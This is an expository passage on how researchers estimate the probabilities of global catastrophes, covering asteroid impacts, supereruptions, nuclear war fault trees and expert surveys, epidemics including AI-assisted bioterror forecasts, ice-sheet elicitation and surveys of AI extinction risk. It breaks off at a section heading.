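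An asteroid's estimated chance of impact can rise and then fall as new observations narrow down its orbit. Early observations fit many slightly different orbits, so the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the encounter form a long, thin line in space. The chance of impact is roughly the share of that line that the Earth covers. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if the possible positions were spread evenly along 1.3 million km, the chance would be about 1%. If new observations cut the line to 410,000 km and the Earth was still on it, the chance would rise to 3.1%. Further observations could then shorten the line so that it no longer crossed the Earth, and the chance would drop to zero.

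A rising probability therefore did not show that the earlier figure was wrong. If astronomers' probabilities are well calibrated, then of the asteroids given a 1% chance of impact, at most a third should later reach 3% and one in a hundred should hit.

NASA still put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in December 2032 at 4.3%, Universe Today reports, and astronomers widely assumed that they would not see it again until 2028. But a team found two short windows in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might detect it, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. The asteroid's predicted position was uncertain by 700 milliarcseconds, and the new measurements were accurate to 50, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule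 Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, De Wit and colleagues (2026) calculated that the asteroid will miss the Moon by 22,900 ± 800 km and ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years.

The asteroid's path stayed much the same throughout, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic, and a few good measurements removed it. Surveys reduce uncertainty about the whole population in the same way, one object at a time. None of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth, and Nugent calculates that excluding them from the impact rate for the 140-metre class would lower it by 38% to 55%.

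### Supereruptions and the missing record

Volcanologists can't do the same for eruptions, because they have no way to establish that a given volcano will stay quiet for a century. They have to rely on past eruptions. A supereruption is one of magnitude 8 or more, where magnitude is

M = log₁₀(erupted mass in kg) − 7

A magnitude 8 eruption ejects a trillion tonnes of material. The latest known eruption of this size was at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago, and the one before that was at Toba in Indonesia, nearly 50,000 years earlier. RAND puts the yearly probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, a return period of about 15,000 years. This probability is over 40 times that of an impact by an asteroid larger than a kilometre.

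The estimates RAND reviewed for the average time between supereruptions range from 14,300 to 714,000 years. The longest comes from a 2004 study by Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, who compiled 42 supereruptions from the past 36 million years. That averages one every 860,000 years, but erosion and later deposits have destroyed or hidden the evidence of many others. Their range extends down to 45,000 years because so little is known about how many eruptions are missing.

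In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years and dealt with the gaps more directly. They assumed that the worldwide rate of eruptions has been constant, so a running total from a complete record would rise in a straight line. The actual totals rise slowly at first and steeply towards the present, because recent eruptions are much more likely to have been recorded. For each size below magnitude 7.5, the team judged by eye the date after which the line looks straight and discarded all earlier eruptions. Most of the remaining eruptions happened in the last 2,000 years.

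The largest eruptions are too rare for a short window, so the team kept the full 100,000 years for those. The database has only four eruptions between magnitude 7.5 and 8.5 in that period. A smooth curve through the smaller sizes suggests there were about three times as many, so about eight may be undiscovered. The final model treats the four as a minimum and allows for up to two more whose magnitude geologists may have underestimated. The result is a return period of 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000.

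Rounding also distorted the record. The database had too many eruptions at exactly magnitude 5, 6 or 7, partly because 163 of them came from an older scale that uses only whole numbers. An eruption at level 6 on that scale could be anywhere from magnitude 6.0 to 6.9, but the database listed it as 6.0, which made large eruptions look rarer than they were. Other values seem to have been rounded to the nearest whole number. Rougier and colleagues grouped eruptions into bins centred on whole numbers to reduce this distortion. An earlier team had used bins that started at whole numbers, which include eruptions rounded up from lower magnitudes. For magnitude 7, that team estimated a return period of 420 years, while Rougier and colleagues estimated 1,200 years.

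The main dispute is whether anything about very large eruptions can be inferred from small ones. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, found that their corrected record gave reliable rates up to magnitude 7. But when extended above magnitude 8, their model implied a maximum size well below that of known eruptions. They concluded that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7. Rougier and colleagues, who include Sparks, accept that their own method would be inappropriate if the largest eruptions work in a fundamentally different way, but they favour missing records as the simpler explanation.

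Ice cores support them to some extent. A very large eruption leaves sulphur in both Greenland and Antarctica, and a team led by Jiamei Lin found three layers at least as large as Taupō's from between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago. Two of the three match no known deposit, as one would expect if geologists have missed eruptions. The team estimates a return period of 14,300 years. But the sulphur content of magma varies widely, so a sulphur-rich eruption could be smaller than its sulphur layer suggests, and three events are only enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of several.

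RAND's figure of 15,000 years is a round number close to the two latest estimates. RAND calls it the best estimate in one place and a lower bound in another, but it is hard to defend as a lower bound because Rougier's interval extends down to 5,200 years.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Rates for asteroids and supereruptions leave out any natural danger that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, tried to limit the risk from all natural causes at once, using only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. With a constant yearly chance of extinction μ, the chance of surviving T years is, as before,

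(1 − μ)^T ≈ e^(−μT)

With μ at 1 in 14,000 and T at 200,000 years, the exponent is −14.3 and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10 million. Almost anyone would reject a rate that makes our existence so unlikely. With μ at 1 in 87,000, or 0.11% per century, the exponent is −2.3 and the chance of survival is about one in ten. A rate that high is doubtful but possible. If we count the record of the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

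These figures are the chances of surviving at a given rate. Estimating how likely that rate is would also require a judgement about how plausible high rates were before taking survival into account. The argument also assumes that past conditions still hold, so it cannot put an upper limit on the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI.

The obvious objection is that a long record of survival might reflect good luck rather than a low rate, which is Baum's observation selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues responded by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of studying its past, and concluded that the effect is unlikely to change their bounds much.

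Suppose, for example, that a species has some fixed chance each year of becoming capable of science, and a high chance of dying out. Most species that succeed do so early, because most of the slower ones die out first. Observers who find that their species is already 200,000 years old would then be very rare, so its age is still evidence of a low extinction rate, and in this case the one-in-a-million bound doesn't weaken at all.

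The result depends on how science arises. If it takes three rare steps in succession, it is much less likely to arise quickly, so the chance of finding such a long record at a rate of 1 in 14,000 rises from 6 in 10 million to about 7 in 100,000. If science could not appear before 200,000 years had passed, every observer would find a record at least that long, and its length would not be evidence about the rate. The authors therefore also compare their bounds with other evidence, such as the extinction rates of other mammals, and find them consistent. Humans could study those mammals whether or not they had survived. Lunar craters have the same advantage, since an impact on the Moon would not have wiped out the people who now count them.

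### From the event to the catastrophe

Humanity's survival also limits how high the risk of extinction from a supereruption can plausibly be. If supereruptions happen every 15,000 years, our species has lived through about 13. If each had a 17% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving them all. But the people who survived the supereruption 74,000 years ago had no global civilization to lose, so their survival shows little about whether a society that depends on grain harvests and trade would collapse.

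To estimate the effects of a supereruption, researchers have to follow a chain of events. The eruption puts sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for a year. RAND expects a supereruption to cool it by perhaps 1 to 2°C for up to three years, with regional changes of up to 4°C in either direction. Estimates of the amount of sulphur dioxide released range from one to ten billion tonnes. The effect on food also depends on where the volcano is and how long it erupts.

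RAND estimates with moderate confidence that the blast and ash would kill tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. It estimates with low confidence that the cooling would kill hundreds of millions to billions, mostly through lost food. RAND found little rigorous research to support the second range. Most of the available figures were speculation, such as a scientist's remark to a news site, or rules of thumb about damage to farming. The death toll from the event that matters most for global catastrophe is therefore close to a guess, even though the event's rate has a published 95% interval.

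Researchers understand the local damage from asteroids much better than the worldwide effects. They have simulated millions of impacts by objects under 300 metres, varying their speed, angle, composition and location. Nugent reports that in some of these simulations an object as large as 200 metres hit a remote area and affected nobody. Dust from a large enough impact could block enough sunlight worldwide to stop photosynthesis, but researchers can test their models of such effects only against proxies such as old craters, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests.

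A well-known graph of expected deaths by asteroid size, which RAND reproduces from the National Academies, rises abruptly at the size where global effects are supposed to begin, but according to the note beneath it, the jump reflects an assumption. The size at which an impact could end humanity is equally uncertain. RAND writes that objects over 1 km could cause human extinction, and that one of 10 km would do so unless people had prepared well ahead. Asteroids of 1 km strike about every 640,000 years, and those of 10 km about every 100 million years. Moving the extinction threshold from 1 km to 10 km therefore lowers the estimated risk by a factor of more than 150, far more than the remaining uncertainty about how often asteroids of either size hit.

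Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, uses a graph to show the probability of a global catastrophe. A curve gives, for every level of harm, the yearly probability of an event at least that harmful, and a line marks the level at which civilization would fail. The probability of catastrophe is the height of the curve where it meets the line. Barrett considers both the curve and the line highly uncertain, partly because a society might cope with growing stress until it passes a tipping point and then collapse. He suggests giving each a probability distribution instead of a single value.

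Experts would have to supply much of those distributions, and a panel would do better to estimate each step separately than to guess at the whole chain at once. For a supereruption, volcanologists can use crystals in old deposits to estimate how much sulphur was released, and climate modellers can estimate the cooling and check their methods against the Pinatubo eruption. Agronomists know a fair amount about how crops respond to cold. Nobody has comparable evidence on whether governments and trade would survive several failed harvests in a row, so the last step would rest almost entirely on judgement.

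## Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change: records and models completed by judgement

Experts estimating the risk from a supereruption can use physical evidence until near the end, when they must judge whether society would survive. For nuclear war they need judgement from the start, because there has been only one war with nuclear weapons and nobody can calculate a rate from a single case. Pandemics and climate change are somewhere in between. Historians have recorded hundreds of epidemics, and climate scientists have models based on physics, but neither the records nor the models cover a global catastrophe.

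### The nuclear record

The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. This record rules out only very high risks. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, considered the 37 years from 1975, roughly when the United States and Russia adopted their present warning systems, to 2012. If the yearly probability of nuclear war were about 8%, the chance of getting through 37 years without one would be 5%. Applying the same 5% threshold to the years from 1945 to 2026 gives a yearly probability of about 3.6%, which would still make war about 97% likely within a century.

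Near misses could add information, but scholars disagree about how near they were. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an attack, and the alarm went no further. In 1995 the Russian warning system flagged a Norwegian scientific rocket as a possible missile from an American submarine. That warning reached Russia's president, who decided not to launch. Scholars can count both incidents as successes for the safeguards or as lucky escapes.

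Experts also disagree about how many crises there have been. Martin Hellman, an engineer who studies nuclear deterrence, put his best estimate at one in 50 years (the Cuban missile crisis) and his high estimate at three. These give a 2% or 6% chance of a crisis each year. Barrett and colleagues extended that range down to zero, in case such crises ended with the Cold War.

### A fault tree for war by mistake

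Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight estimate the risk of disasters that have never happened by analysing the sequences of events that could cause them. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, sees promise in doing the same for nuclear deterrence but warns that the methods are hard to transfer. Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for one route to war, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack.

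In the American system, operators respond to a first sign of incoming missiles by holding a Missile Display Conference to check the data. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president decides whether to launch. The public figures cover 1977 to 1983, when each year had 43 to 255 display conferences and either two threat conferences or none. No attack conference is known to have occurred in the United States.

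A simplified version of the tree shows how the calculation works. For one country, in a period of low tension, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

threat conferences per year × P(attack conference) × P(launch)

Threat conferences averaged 0.86 a year, which implies about 32 over 37 years, and none led to an attack conference. When no failure has occurred, Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the number of cases. After n cases without a failure, the average probability of failure is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/34 here. For the launch decision they had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, so the average is 1/3. The table shows the result and how it changes with the inputs.

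| Inputs | Threat conferences per year | P(attack conference) | P(launch) | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.86 | 1/34 | 1/3 | 0.84% |
| Twice as many alarms | 1.71 | 1/65 | 1/3 | 0.88% |
| Very cautious leader | 0.86 | 1/34 | 1/100 | 0.025% |
| Very trigger-happy leader | 0.86 | 1/34 | 9/10 | 2.3% |

Doubling the number of alarms hardly changes the result, because every alarm that operators dismissed is also evidence that they are good at dismissing alarms. Barrett and colleagues found a similar effect in their full model, where cutting the rate of false alarms reduced the risk by less than one would expect. But the result is directly proportional to the launch probability, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Barrett and colleagues found no historical cases of a launch decision during a crisis, so they let the launch probability take any value from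 0 to 1.

Crises contribute about half of the risk in the full model, even though its inputs imply that the two countries spend an average of only 14 hours a year in one. In the model, an unresolved alarm from just one type of sensor can count as a sign of attack during a crisis. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when the leader has to decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm, about 3.5 minutes. That chance is about 1% with 16 minutes to decide, as for a missile launched from the other country's territory, and 75% with one minute, as for a missile from a nearby submarine. If both countries credibly moved their submarines away from each other's coasts, the median estimate of the total risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

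Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range, and got a median of 0.9% a year with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3% and widened the range in relative terms, to between 0.001% and 5%. If the rate stayed constant, the first range would mean a 2% to 99.9% chance of war over a century.

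The authors put less weight on the values than on the ranges and trends. They suspect some inputs are too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail. The fault tree depends on opinion in places where it appears to use data. For example, its rate of nuclear terrorism comes from a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, and the survey's answer options probably pushed the estimates up.

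### Asking nuclear experts directly

A survey can cover every route to nuclear war at once. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the largest so far in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They recruited 110 domain experts and 41 superforecasters through the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, and asked them for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. These participants typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and explained their answers in writing. A separate group of 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

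| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median is equivalent to about 0.25% a year. This estimate covers deliberate attacks and every pair of hostile countries, yet it is less than a third of the fault tree's median for mistaken launches by the United States and Russia alone. The two figures are for different events, since a launch would not necessarily kill 10 million people. Some participants gave low estimates because they thought only an extensive attack on cities could kill that many. But the gap also suggests that most of the experts would consider some of the fault tree's inputs too high, and the launch probability is an obvious candidate.

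It is harder to explain why the experts' median was five times the superforecasters'. Williams and colleagues asked both groups to choose between statements about how robust deterrence is, whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, and two other disputed issues. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, so people who describe deterrence in similar terms can evidently still give very different estimates of the risk.

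The survey also asked how various events would change the forecasts. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Multiplying these figures would put more than half of the total risk in futures where China has invaded. Yet when experts divided the risk between conflicts, their median share for China and the United States was only 10 to 15%. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because multiplying medians from different people may not give a reliable result and an invasion could make other wars more likely, but they are a reason to doubt that the experts' forecasts came from one consistent picture of the future. A third of the participants also had at least one forecast removed from the analysis because it was incoherent or contradicted their written explanation, although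 the removed forecasts made up fewer than 5% of the total.

Earlier surveys are difficult to compare with this one because they asked about different events. In 1997, 11 experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. Lugar's 79 experts gave 20% for a nuclear attack anywhere within ten years, and none happened. Williams and colleagues converted the medians from earlier surveys to yearly rates, which ranged from about 0.05% for nuclear weapons killing at least a tenth of humanity to 2.2% for any nuclear attack. Definitions therefore explain part of this range. But Barrett and colleagues' 90% range is even wider, although it uses a single definition and a single model.

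In the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee set up at the request of the US Congress concluded that there is little direct evidence for the probability of nuclear war and that analysts often have only expert opinion to rely on. The committee doubted that an overall figure would be of much use for policy and saw more value in smaller questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation, or which of two measures would reduce a risk more. The submarine result answers a question of this kind, because moving the submarines lowers the estimate whether or not the starting figure of 0.9% is right, although the size of the reduction still depends on the model. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) likewise sets out the routes to war without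 estimating the total probability.

The severity of a nuclear war is uncertain too. Physicists can estimate the immediate deaths from a nuclear explosion fairly well, but the National Academies committee found that fires, climate effects and society's response are much less well understood. Forecasters can leave most of these questions open when they estimate the chance of 10 million deaths, but they would have to answer them to estimate the chance of civilizational collapse.

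### The sizes of past epidemics

Epidemics are common enough to count. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 395 from 1600 to 1945. They stopped there because later vaccines and treatments changed how epidemics end. They had death tolls for 182 epidemics, knew that another 108 had each killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the remaining 105.

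They measured each epidemic by its intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918–1920 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The probability that an epidemic exceeds intensity i follows a curve that, for large epidemics, becomes a power law:

P(intensity > i) ∝ i^(−0.71)

Under this law, raising the intensity threshold tenfold leaves about a fifth as many epidemics at or above it. The probability falls so slowly as intensity rises that the theoretical curve has no finite average, so any estimate of expected deaths depends on where the analyst chooses to cut the curve off.

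Calculating a return period also requires the number of epidemics per year. On the fitted curve, about one epidemic in 285 is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues estimate that the return period of such an event was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years today, because their record shows far fewer new epidemics between 2000 and 2019. Since 1600 its yearly probability has varied between 0.27% and 1.9%, although part of the early variation may come from changes in record-keeping. Other researchers have found that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000, partly because people changed the environment. If the present rate tripled, the return period would fall to 127 years.

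The published 95% interval for today's return period is 332 to 489 years, which is narrow for such a rare event. Marani and colleagues calculated it by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50% in either direction. That allows for errors in the old figures, but not for a wrong choice of method. When they fitted a standard model with a constant rate to the data, the return period was 235 years, well outside the interval. The 50% range is also too small for the largest event on record, the 1918 influenza. They used 32 million deaths, while published estimates go up to 100 million.

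Medicine and public health make it harder to predict new epidemics from old ones. Covid-19 killed about 2.5 million people a year, an intensity with a return period of 59 years. But restrictions prevented many deaths, and modelling for some countries suggests that an unchecked epidemic could have killed eight times as many. An epidemic that severe has a return period of 209 years, which gives a 38% chance of at least one in a century. The right figure for planning depends on how well governments would respond next time, which cannot be estimated from the historical curve.

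In a conference summary by Marani and colleagues, the same approach gives a return period of less than 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most of humanity, if a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. The 1918 influenza killed less than 2% of the world's population, and the estimate extends the curve to an intensity nearly 90 times that of the most extreme event on record. The power law fits over almost four orders of magnitude, which is some reason to extend it a little further. The data don't show whether it still holds for a disease that would run out of people to infect.

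### Epidemics that people cause

An epidemic from a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack could come from a pathogen that would never have evolved naturally, so the size and frequency of past epidemics are a poor guide to it. Researchers have therefore asked experts and forecasters to estimate the risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

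| Assumption | Experts' median for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a risk of 1.5%.

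A later panel did not adopt that figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. But people may also have treated a test score as a sign of much broader ability when it was hypothetical, then given it less weight once it was real.

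Parry and colleagues compared some of the forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three main tasks. In the experiment, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%.

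Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems reasonable, since the models dated from mid-2025 and novices are only one possible source of an outbreak. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that narrowed after people saw the results and each other's forecasts.

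*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a simple model of attacks by lone individuals, built from case studies, elicitation and reference classes. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. These probabilities are close to the survey's, but the model is partly based on expert opinion, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two methods were independent.

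### Ice sheets and the upper end of climate change

Climate scientists have a long record of temperatures and can use physical models to estimate how much a given quantity of emissions would warm the planet. Ice sheets are much harder to project, because nobody has watched one collapse. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* compares projections of how much Antarctica will add to sea level by 2100. Three have medians of 2, 4 and 12 cm. A 2016 model by DeConto and Pollard, in which tall ice cliffs collapse into the sea, gives an average of 64 cm or 105 cm, depending on how high the modellers assumed the sea stood in the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago.

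When models disagree this much, researchers can ask experts to weigh them. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, defended an earlier ice-sheet elicitation against critics who wanted to combine the experts' uncertainty differently. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* describes a later exercise of the same type. The organisers told experts to assume 5°C of warming by 2100. For each ice sheet, the experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice flow into the sea. The organisers then used the experts' answers to test questions to weight them by Cooke's method.

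To get a total, the organisers also need to know whether the processes vary together, which experts' separate estimates for each one do not show. Suppose the contributions of three ice sheets to sea level each follow a bell-shaped distribution, with a 5% chance of exceeding the median by at least 33 cm. If the contributions are independent, the 95th percentile of the total is 57 cm above its median, because an extreme loss from one ice sheet will usually coincide with ordinary losses from the others. If they rise and fall together, it is 99 cm above.

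*Public understanding of climate change-related sea-level rise* reports a structured elicitation which found that the sea could rise by more than 2 metres by 2100 in an unlikely case with high emissions. This is well above the likely range of 0.29 to 1.10 metres that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave across its scenarios in 2019. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because a "likely" range deliberately leaves out the extremes, which are the outcomes that matter for a catastrophe.

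Even a careful elicitation gives little information about those extremes, because an expert who gives three percentiles has not described what lies beyond the 95th. If the median is 20 cm and the 95th percentile is 60 cm, a normal curve through both puts the one-in-a-thousand level at 95 cm, while a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, puts it at 158 cm. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* reports that projections based on real judgements about Antarctica also depended considerably on the choice of curve, especially in the tails. With a normal curve, the 90% range for 2100 was 14 to 55 cm. Adding instrumental measurements and evidence from past climates changed it only to 15 to 55 cm, so nearly all the information about 2100 came from the experts.

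A sea-level rise of 2 metres would still not be a global catastrophe by itself. Its effects would depend on how fast it happened, whether countries built defences or moved people in time, and whether migration and crop losses led to wider conflict. Organisers can test glaciologists on ice losses that satellites will soon measure, but they would find it much harder to write test questions about whether governments survive losing their coastal cities.

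### Human choice and changing rates

People often group nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as human-caused risks, in contrast to asteroids and volcanoes. The label helps identify risks whose yearly rate should not be assumed constant. Emissions can rise or fall, governments can change how they deploy missiles, and farming and trade can bring people into contact with new diseases. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly rates from a 2022 forecasting tournament. It finds that domain experts expected the risk from engineered pandemics to nearly double, and the risk from natural ones to rise by half, between the 2020s and the 2030s and 2040s. They expected the engineered risk to decline after 2050.

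Climate and nuclear researchers handle human choice very differently, however. Climate scientists can mostly set it aside by fixing the emissions or the warming in advance, as the ice-sheet organisers did with 5°C. A reader who expects less warming can ask for estimates of another scenario made with the same method. The 5% estimate for nuclear catastrophe includes every participant's private forecast of diplomacy, arms control and leadership over two decades. Williams and colleagues separated out a little of this by asking about six policies, such as a secure communications network between leaders. The median expert thought all six together would halve the risk, but gave the network only a 15% chance of being adopted within three years.

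The risks also differ in what evidence remains once human choice is set aside. For ice sheets, there are physics, measurements and traces of past climates, and for natural pandemics, there are records of deaths over four centuries. For war by mistake, there are seven years of American alarm counts and one leader's decision in 1995. For engineered epidemics, there are case studies of attackers, tests of AI systems and a trial with 153 novices, none of which measures how often such epidemics occur. A single base rate for "human-caused catastrophes" would average over these differences and make the estimate for any one type of catastrophe worse.

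## Artificial intelligence: estimates without a record of catastrophes

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, and AI has no long record of smaller disasters to extrapolate from, as epidemics do. To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, researchers ask people for an overall figure, split one path to catastrophe into steps and estimate each step, or build models that combine test results with expert judgement. All three methods rely mostly on judgement, but splitting a path into steps at least shows readers which judgements matter most.

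### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied.

Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction. The broadest was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The median was also 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version limited to catastrophes that result from people's inability to control AI.

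The median probability was 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5% for extinction caused by AI in any way. The first should not be higher than the second, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. But the answers to the two questions differed much less than the medians did. On the broader question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% on the question about control. That difference of four percentage points could be due to chance, but it was enough to move the median from 5% to 10% because people tend to answer in round numbers.

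Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Grace, in *FAQ* (2025), replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents received $50, and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, having at most discussed the topic a few times, also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that a worried minority produced the result, but it also suggests that the figure depends little on specialist knowledge.

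The 5% has also been stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5% each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave such machines a 50% chance of being feasible moved from 2060 to 2047. The risk need not depend on the date, but 5% may partly be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Grace objects that someone who thought the chance was tiny would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. The mean, unlike the median, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023.

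Answers about timing were less consistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Grace ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Different groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. It used a version of the broadest AI Impacts question that also assumed AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range in about an hour. AI researchers had given a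 median of 5% and a mean of 16%. People who choose to attend such a talk are not a representative sample, and the added assumption probably raised their answers. Still, an hour of argument would not move a well-informed estimate of asteroid impacts by 20 percentage points.

Individual researchers sometimes publish figures much higher than the survey medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams might give a much lower figure for a world with regulation, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

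### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute deals with part of this problem by stating some of the conditions in the question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's regular panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and other experts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey wave from May and June 2026, in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe under two scenarios. A catastrophe meant the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

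| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. A single figure for 2100 also requires a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 25% chance, the overall risk would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, it would be 6%.

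An earlier wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best description of 2030. The institute reported the results as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by then. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that a forecaster who was sure progress would be moderate, but expected some colleagues to disagree, could answer 23% while giving rapid progress almost no chance. The institute later corrected its wording.

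The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Participants who wrote about the larger catastrophe disagreed about what would happen between smaller disasters and one that killed a tenth of humanity. Some expected the smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one that large could happen. Forecasts of the largest events therefore depend partly on how forecasters expect governments to react to smaller ones.

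### A Delphi study of 24 risks

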